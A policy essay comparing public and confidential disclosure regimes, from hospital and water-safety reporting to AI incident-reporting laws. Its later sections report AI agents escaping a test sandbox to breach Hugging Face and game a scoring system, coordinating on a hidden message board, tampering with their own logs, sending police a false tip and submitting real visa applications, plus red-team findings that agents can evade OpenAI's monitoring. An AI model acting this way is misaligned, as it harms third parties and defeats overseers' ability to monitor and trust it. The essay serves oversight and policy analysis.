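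All three groups of hospitals said they had put most of their effort that year into the same things, such as pain control and preventing falls. The differences appeared in the areas that the report rated, so the hospitals in the public report weren't simply keener on improvement. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals thought less of the report than managers elsewhere did, and those with the worst maternity scores were the most critical of its data, but they still acted on it.

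Losing patients doesn't seem to have been why they did so. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by the employers' workers and their families, and found no shift towards better hospitals. Only 4 percent of the people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first couple of months. But many remembered it. Before publication, 40 percent of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63 percent could shortly afterwards, and 46 percent still could two years later.

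Hibbard and colleagues conclude that hospitals were protecting their reputations. Losing business may have been less of a threat than usual, because most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals would usually have had to change doctors too.

The groups differed in more than their audience. Hibbard and colleagues could not choose which hospitals were in the public report. All 24 were in the area where the Alliance bought care, so they may already have been under pressure from the employers who paid them. The confidential reports also contained less about how other hospitals had done, so a manager whose hospital scored poorly might not have known how many others had done better.

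The advantage of publication over private feedback also depends on how the data are analyzed. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size and the precision of their scores, hospitals with public or private reports improved more than those with none, and by similar amounts. The public group improved more than the private group only after the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen. That hospital was in the public group, so there is no good reason to ignore it.

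The study is therefore strong evidence that publication made hospitals work on their published weaknesses, but weaker evidence that patients did better than they would have after private feedback. Working on those weaknesses may also have taken attention away from other work. The Commonwealth Fund reports that when a later Wisconsin scheme published figures on groups of doctors, the groups improved in many areas but could act on only some of the measures and had to choose between them.

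### Telling water customers what the state already knew

American water suppliers have long had to report breaches of drinking-water standards to their state. In 1996 Congress required them to tell their customers too, once a year. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could make it available in other ways.

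Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that having to mail the reports cut violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. In their summary of the research, they explain that large suppliers had been breaking the rules about once every two years. After a cut of that size, the suppliers would have done so about once every three years.

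Customers could not switch suppliers. They could buy bottled water, but drinking water is such a small part of household use that the supplier would barely notice. The suppliers also learned nothing about their own violations, since they had already reported them to the state. Bennear and Olmstead therefore thought the most likely explanation was political, with managers expecting complaints from residents and local politicians.

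Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) complicated this account with a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, which followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish the report, for example in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide it on request. The researchers matched suppliers above and below this cut-off that were similar in other ways, such as whether they drew water from rivers or wells.

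Publication reduced health violations by about a third, from roughly 0.12 a year per supplier to 0.08, and the effect lasted for the four years studied. Mailing the report to each household had no clear additional effect, making a small difference in one version of the analysis and none in another. The national evidence therefore suggests that publishing the violations at all mattered more than reaching every customer.

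Baker and colleagues also found that suppliers responded about as much whatever the income, race, education or politics of the county they served. They take this as a sign that managers learned to run their systems better and that public pressure was not the main cause. The inference is shaky, because people of every income and party object to bacteria in their water. The two explanations could also both be true, since a manager who already knows about each violation may study the causes more carefully when she has to explain them to her neighbours.

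The suppliers that had to do more to publicise their reports were also larger, so they may have had more staff and money to fix problems. Baker and colleagues adjusted for size, but the effect disappeared in one version of the analysis when they excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. Large suppliers may account for much of the national result.

Some of the reported improvement may also not be real. Earlier research by Bennear and others found that suppliers sometimes took water samples in ways that made violations less likely to show up. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally, because state offices kept the records of individual samples on paper. They did check whether suppliers had killed more bacteria by adding so much disinfectant that its harmful by-products exceeded legal limits. They found no sign of this, although those violations were rare and some by-products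 had no legal limit at the time.

### Putting mine-safety records in front of investors

The US mine-safety regulator was already publishing its inspection records online when Congress required some mine owners to publish them again. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains that they must also make a separate filing when they receive certain serious orders, such as an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners could be killed or badly hurt at any moment.

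Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, they found that the new filings reduced safety citations by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. The drop in productivity suggests that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would not have slowed them down much.

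Investors reacted to safety information in financial filings even though it was already public. When an imminent danger order appeared in a company's financial filing as well as on the mine-safety regulator's website, the company's share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the order appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings by more than twice as much. Many investors presumably never visited the website or could not make sense of it, but they read company filings every day.

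Of these cases, this one comes closest to changing only the audience, because the facts were the same. The records were already public, though, so it doesn't compare secrecy with publicity. The case shows that information can be public for years without reaching the people whose reaction a company fears. An AI developer's incident report in an obscure state database might have little effect until a journalist, insurer or large customer saw it in a source they already checked.

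Congress passed the law about three months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people. A publicly traded company owned the mine, so similar companies may have been under more pressure than private ones to improve, regardless of what they had to file. Preparing the filings may also have drawn senior executives' attention to records that only mine managers had dealt with before. The sample contained 151 owners that report to the SEC (Woody, *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*). Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, discuss how far the result applies beyond mining.

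### When surgeons avoid the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart-surgery death rates for individual surgeons as well as hospitals, which gave surgeons a reason to refuse the patients most likely to die.

Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but an imperfect adjustment removes only part of a surgeon's reason to avoid very ill patients. If a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1 percent risk of dying and 20 with a 10 percent risk, but the state's formula puts the second group's risk at only 6 percent, an average of 2.8 patients will die while the formula predicts 2.

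| | Deaths the formula expects | Deaths on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on all 100 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 | 40% worse than expected |
| Refuses the 20 sickest | 0.8 | 0.8 | As expected |

After refusing the 20 sickest patients, the surgeon looks much better but is no more skilful. If those patients have a 20 percent risk of dying without surgery, 10 percentage points higher than with it, two more of them will die on average, and no surgeon's published figures will include those deaths.

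David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication began. They included everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack so as to count patients whom surgeons had turned away.

Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards were introduced, the patients chosen for bypass surgery were healthier on average, which is what would happen if surgeons were avoiding the sickest. Sicker patients benefited in one way, as they became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them. Overall, though, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. They conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

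In 1998, Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of New York. They reported that elderly New Yorkers had become more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack, and no more likely to leave the state for one. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent among elderly patients in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally.

These findings don't rule out avoidance, because surgeons can operate on more people overall while turning down the riskiest. Dranove and colleagues found that the extra operations went to healthier patients. In a Pennsylvania survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63 percent of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. It is less certain that the harm outweighed the benefits, because that finding rests on two states in the first few years of their programmes. Surgeons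 may also have become less worried as the adjustments improved.

Neither state compared public figures with confidential ones, but at about the same time, surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results among themselves. They also visited each other's hospitals and were trained in how to improve. Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1996 that deaths after bypass surgery then fell 24 percent below the expected number. The visits and training may have mattered more than the confidentiality. Still, the surgeons improved without public figures, which would have given them a reason to refuse patients.

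### Why bank ratings stay secret

Bank examiners in the United States rate every bank from 1 (the best) to 5, based on things like its loans, its managers and how easily it could raise cash. Regulators share the rating with the bank but not with the public, and the bank isn't allowed to publish it.

One worry is that publishing a bank's bad rating could make the bank fail. Imagine a bank that owes its depositors $100 million. Its loans are worth $105 million if borrowers repay them on schedule, but only $84 million if the bank has to sell them in a hurry. The bank can pay everyone as long as most people leave their money in. If a bad rating, such as a 4, makes all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank will run out while still owing $16 million. Even a depositor who thinks the loans are sound has a reason to withdraw early, because the last people in the queue lose their money.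 Deposit insurance protects most households, but not a company with millions in its account.

If only the regulator knows about the weakness, it can make the bank raise more capital over several months. Secrecy also encourages managers to be frank with examiners, much as confidentiality encourages pilots to report mistakes to NASA. But it also lets a regulator put off acting on a bad rating without anyone outside noticing.

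Regulators publish some results of stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the US government published results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors had feared that any of the banks might be insolvent, so it reassured them to learn which ones needed money and how much. The Treasury had also promised to supply the capital if private investors would not, so depositors who read that a bank was short of money also knew that it would get some.

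Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra weigh up this kind of disclosure in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). They think publication is beneficial overall because it can make the financial system more stable, but they identify several costs besides panic:

- Banks may choose investments that look good in the test, even if others would be better in the long run.
- Banks that lend to each other share the risk of bad luck. They may stop doing so once everyone knows which bank has been unlucky.
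- Investors may do less research of their own if they can rely on the official results. Regulators then learn less from share prices, which can warn them about problems that their own tests missed.

The success of the 2009 stress tests is a poor argument for publishing examination ratings, particularly if nobody has promised to support the banks that do badly. A stress test applies the same hypothetical recession to every large bank, which makes the results easier to compare. An examiner's rating includes a judgement about a bank's managers, and regulators rate thousands of small banks that couldn't count on a government rescue.

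### Cyberattacks and two kinds of notice

American rules on cyberattacks are meant to give investors and the government separate notices. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to tell the public about an attack within four business days of deciding that it would matter to investors. Companies must describe the attack's nature and likely effects, but can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The US attorney general can delay the notice if publishing it would seriously threaten public safety or national security.

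The second notice would go confidentially to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to report attacks to the agency. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), Congress was responding to major attacks, such as the one on the Colonial fuel pipeline, that had exposed the limits of voluntary reporting.

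CISA has still not put the law into effect. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though companies can report voluntarily and ask CISA to keep their reports confidential.

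Once the rule applies, companies will have 72 hours to report an attack after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report paying a ransom. A listed power company that found intruders in its control system on a Monday morning would have to tell CISA by Thursday morning, even if it didn't yet know how much damage they had done. If the company took two weeks to conclude that the attack would matter to investors, it would then have up to four business days to notify the public. By then, CISA could have warned other power companies to look for the same intruders.

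An early public notice could alert the attackers that the company had found them, or reveal to other criminals a weakness that the company hadn't yet fixed. Criminals can also exploit the duty to publish. In November 2023, a ransomware gang said it had reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

The two notices differ in content and deadline, so comparing them would not show what informing each audience adds. Many companies also object to reporting the same attack several times, and commenters asked CISA to align its rule with existing ones. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into this.

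CISA has meanwhile improved its existing form. Since November it has asked whether an attack involved malware, an insider or people being tricked, and it describes attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary that security staff use. This should make related attacks easier to spot and avoid the kind of inconsistent labels that made reports about GM's ignition switch hard to compare.

### When adding the public helps

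Three features of the information go a long way towards explaining these results.

| Information | Is it fair to compare disclosers? | Can they avoid hard cases? | Can publicity cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water violations | Yes, the same legal limits apply | No, but they can choose samples carefully | Very little |
| Mine-safety records | Mostly, since one regulator inspects them all | Only by closing or selling a mine | Very little |
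| Maternity results | Fairly, after adjusting for patients' health | Partly, by referring risky pregnancies elsewhere | Very little |
| Deaths in heart surgery | Only if the adjustment is good | Yes, by refusing patients | Yes, to patients whom surgeons refuse |
| Bank examination ratings | Partly, since examiners use judgement | Partly, by lending less to risky borrowers | Yes, by starting a run |
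| A cyberattack in progress | Not usually | No | Yes, until the company has fixed the weakness |

Avoiding hard cases can help people. If a water supplier stopped using a polluted well to avoid a violation, its customers would be better off. But avoidance does harm when the hard case is a person who needs the service. Suppose AI companies had to publish how often their chatbots gave dangerous replies to people who mentioned suicide. A company could lower its figure by making the chatbot end every such conversation immediately, but then people who might have been persuaded to call a helpline would get no reply.

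Keeping the figure confidential would make companies less tempted to game it but would also reduce the pressure on them to improve. It would be better to publish both the share of these conversations that went badly and the share that the chatbot ended, so that readers would notice if a company improved one figure by making the other worse. New York could similarly have published outcomes for all heart attack patients in each area alongside the surgeons' death rates.

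Unfair comparisons between companies can sometimes be fixed too. Suicide will come up far more often with a chatbot for therapists' patients than with one that helps people with spreadsheets, so companies would have to publish a rate per conversation about suicide rather than a total. Even the rate would be misleading if one company's users were much more unwell than another's, and officials might need to see the conversations to adjust for that.

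When publicity causes the harm, the danger often passes with time. A method for getting an AI model to help make a weapon is much less dangerous to publish once every developer has blocked it. An overseer could receive the details immediately and publish them after the fix, as long as it set a publication date in advance so that a developer couldn't keep the problem secret by never fixing it. Setting a date for disclosing a bank's weakness is harder, because depositors may panic at any time until the bank has raised more money.

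## Confidential safety reports from AI developers

Three American states and the EU have passed laws that make developers of the most capable AI models report serious safety incidents to government. The first major case to test California's law came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A state official later said that OpenAI hadn't been obliged to report the break-in.

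### Who must report, and how fast

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the rules.

| Rule | In force | Who receives reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
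| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states have only 24 hours to warn the police or another authority that can deal with the danger.

The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. These companies must report "critical safety incidents", which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define identically. There are four kinds:

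- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

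Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta hasn't signed and must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

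California requires little detail in incident reports. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The EU's code also requires a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. To encourage reporting, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

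The public can't use California's public records law to obtain these reports. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes a similar exemption from public records law in Illinois but none in New York. Each state must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

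Every three months, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the states a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. An assessment might examine whether the agents that write a company's code could disable its security systems. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to assess less. They also criticise limits on sharing these summaries, because a state emergency agency may not have the expertise to judge a threat to national security.

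From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety frameworks. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit. It must also send the redacted copy to the state, which can ask to see the rest.

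### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly the company realised what had happened.

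| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

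Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why that was doubtful. The test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to complete their task. It was even harder to show that a breach with limited financial damage had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

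On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published more evidence of deception. They reported that the agents had coordinated on a hidden message board and tampered with records of their own actions. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring system, so lawyers could still argue about whether they had deceived their developer. But a company with 15 days from 20 July to determine whether the breach was reportable would have had to decide by 4 August, three weeks before this evidence was published.

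OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. One of the two models in the July test was an internal prototype, and if it had acted alone, its developer might have argued that the Act didn't apply.

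The public learned about the breach from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and the inquiry by METR and Redwood. The researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

The researchers found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the test answers, as early accounts had said. They also found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

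However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The inquiry covered less than three weeks, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which would help show whether the agents had been under unusual pressure to succeed.

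A regulator would want to know all of this, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation. But a report under SB 53 might not have revealed much of it either, because OpenAI could have met the requirement with a date, a reason and a few sentences.

### Why near misses fall outside the law

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. Most of the definition in the state laws covers only harmful events. If a model escapes and does something that could have killed someone but didn't, the developer usually doesn't have to report it.

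In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent undermines its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told it to take. These count even if they affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and treats attacks on an AI system or its data as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. These invented examples show the difference.

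| Event | State laws | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes control and causes a death | Must report | Control incident |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's network, but nobody is hurt | Probably no duty to report | Control incident |
| An agent nearly escapes, but an engineer happens to notice | No duty to report | Near miss |
| An agent hides its activity from its developer during ordinary work | Must report only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Control incident |
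| A thief copies a model's weights but hasn't used them yet | No duty to report until someone is hurt | Cybersecurity incident |

The clearest gap in the state laws is that developers don't have to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt. Officials would need to know sooner to warn other developers about the thief's methods or try to recover the weights. The EU's code requires developers to report such a theft within five days.

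One argument for a high reporting threshold is that it keeps the number of reports small, so officials are less likely to miss an important one, as they did with GM's ignition switch. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The government will hear about an incident that has killed 50 people even without a reporting law. Early reports are most useful when the harm is still small or hasn't happened. The deception category covers some of these cases, but a developer has to know how deceptive and dangerous an incident was before it can tell whether the category applies. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because officials need the report to find that out.

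### When nobody notices

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't help while the incident goes unnoticed. During a test in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic might well have met the deadline.

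In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI had known about the breach sooner.

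Even a prompt report to California might not have reached Australia, because SB 53's list of bodies with which officials may share reports doesn't include foreign governments or the organisations affected by an incident. A separate duty to tell the victim would have been more useful to the people running the portal.

Anthropic also found that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a real US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form didn't load, it found the real one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, before officials had processed any of them. Anthropic itself told the government and has since changed how it runs its tests.

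The application in May was harmless, but it could have served as a warning. If Anthropic had noticed it and blocked its test models from government websites, the other 19 applications and the false police tip might not have happened. Requiring companies to report near misses would also give them a reason to look for such incidents, though it could discourage a company that would rather not know about them from looking.

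### GovAI's seven proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The 2026 incidents support all seven, but each recommendation also has a drawback.

| Recommendation | Support from the 2026 incidents | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | One visa application came months before the other 19 | Officials may receive more reports than they can read |
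| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test | Companies may run easier tests to avoid having failures to report |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry | A full investigation could take months and expose trade secrets |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to find that its agents were responsible | People who run open models on their own computers could remove any identifying marks |
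| Specify what data developers must keep | Agents tampered with records of their own actions | Complete logs are costly to store and may contain private conversations |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | Hoefer notes that a frank report could help someone suing the company | Careless companies might escape penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them, and share the lessons | Several developers had similar incidents within months | Details of a weakness could help attackers, and checking repairs takes staff |

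The worry about discouraging difficult tests is serious. A developer that tests its models rigorously will discover more bad behaviour than one that runs a few easy tests, and it shouldn't look worse to regulators as a result. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting a minimum standard for tests so that companies can't avoid reporting by testing less. For ongoing incidents, they would accept a brief notice followed by a full account.

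The number of near-miss reports depends on how lawmakers define a near miss. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These included escapes from test environments, faked results and attempted cover-ups. An office with a few competent staff could investigate 44 such cases, but not every false claim by a coding agent that it had finished a task.

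Independent investigators would need far more access than the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Requiring a full investigation only for the worst incidents would limit the burden, but someone other than the developer would have to decide which incidents qualify.

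Legal protection is harder to design for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can protect a pilot who reports an innocent mistake because someone else can still investigate the airline. With an AI incident, the company that reports it is usually the one that may have been negligent. Lawmakers could still follow the FAA and protect only the report, leaving prosecutors free to use emails and logs. They could also deny protection to a company that had ignored an earlier warning.

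OpenAI supports a narrower change. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications or the false police tip, because the agents didn't need to bypass any security to send a form.

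The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is about making the existing law work. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they consider triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, one of the state's most important early decisions. This is sensible preparation, but triage can't help with incidents that companies never report. Several of the people behind the paper have a stake in the subject. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

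Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how they were using the agreement. A regulator that received reports from all of them could check whether a warning had reached everyone who needed it.

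### Reports from the public and about smaller models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law covers too few systems. It applies only to models trained with a huge amount of computing power, but how much harm an agent can do also depends on what it is connected to. A small model that can make payments from a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a much larger one that can only answer questions.

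Open models create another gap, because their developers can't see what happens when people download them and run them on their own computers. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power malicious software that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want businesses that build, distribute or use AI agents to report incidents too, and want the state to judge risk by how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it.

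This would give officials more complete information, but it would involve thousands of businesses that have never written an incident report. One faulty agent used by 500 shops could produce 500 reports, or none if every shop assumed that another had reported it. Matias and Zhang recommend common standards for reports and easier ways to file them. But the banking example showed that making reports too easy to file can encourage companies to report everything. It would be better to start with businesses whose agents can do serious damage, such as agents that control medical equipment or large payments.

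Members of the public, like developers, can already report to California in confidence through an online form linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

That choice keeps the office from being overwhelmed, but the public may know things that developers don't. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A victim can report harm without knowing which company's model caused it, so better ways of tracing agents would also help. Officials could prioritise detailed reports from affected organisations and look for patterns in the rest.

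A user can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but only people inside a company can report that its unreleased model tried to disable its monitoring. If employees responsible for managing risk tell the authorities about a serious danger, SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

### What the federal government is doing

No federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states do require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data, and listed companies must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors. But if a company sees alarming behaviour in a test and no data leaks, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

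In October 2026, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. That process could cover the whole country and bring reports to officials who understand threats to national security. But Congress hasn't passed a law to back up the demand, so an unwilling company has considerable freedom to resist. Companies may also hesitate to be candid until they know who can read their reports and whether prosecutors can use them.

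The voluntary federal guidance calls for much more detail than California does. It recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Companies can share what they learn with the three agencies that wrote the guidance.

California could make parts of this guidance binding on some companies. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal standards, including those that appear only in guidance, in place of California's own reporting rules if the standards are at least as strict and meet certain other conditions. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards would then break state law if it failed to meet them. The weakness is that following them would be optional, and most developers would probably keep to California's narrower rules unless the federal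 option spared them from reporting to several governments.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, though none is law. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. That would directly address near misses, but lawmakers would have to define an attempt to evade oversight more clearly than the states have defined deception.

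Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An incident report might therefore reveal a reckless practice that broke no federal rule.
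- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal tests. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent such harm, but also a reason to word their reports cautiously. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

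### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An overseer that receives only a company's own account can't easily tell what the company left out. Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company, which gives regulators and the public another source of information.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

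These evaluators can find problems that would never appear in an incident report. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

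A company that monitors less of its AI activity will report fewer incidents because it discovers fewer. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious control incidents in a year. One monitors all its agents, the other monitors a quarter of them, and both notice every incident among the agents they monitor. The first will report 20 incidents and the second about five, so the more careful company will look four times as dangerous. An evaluator who knows how much each company monitors can correct for the difference.

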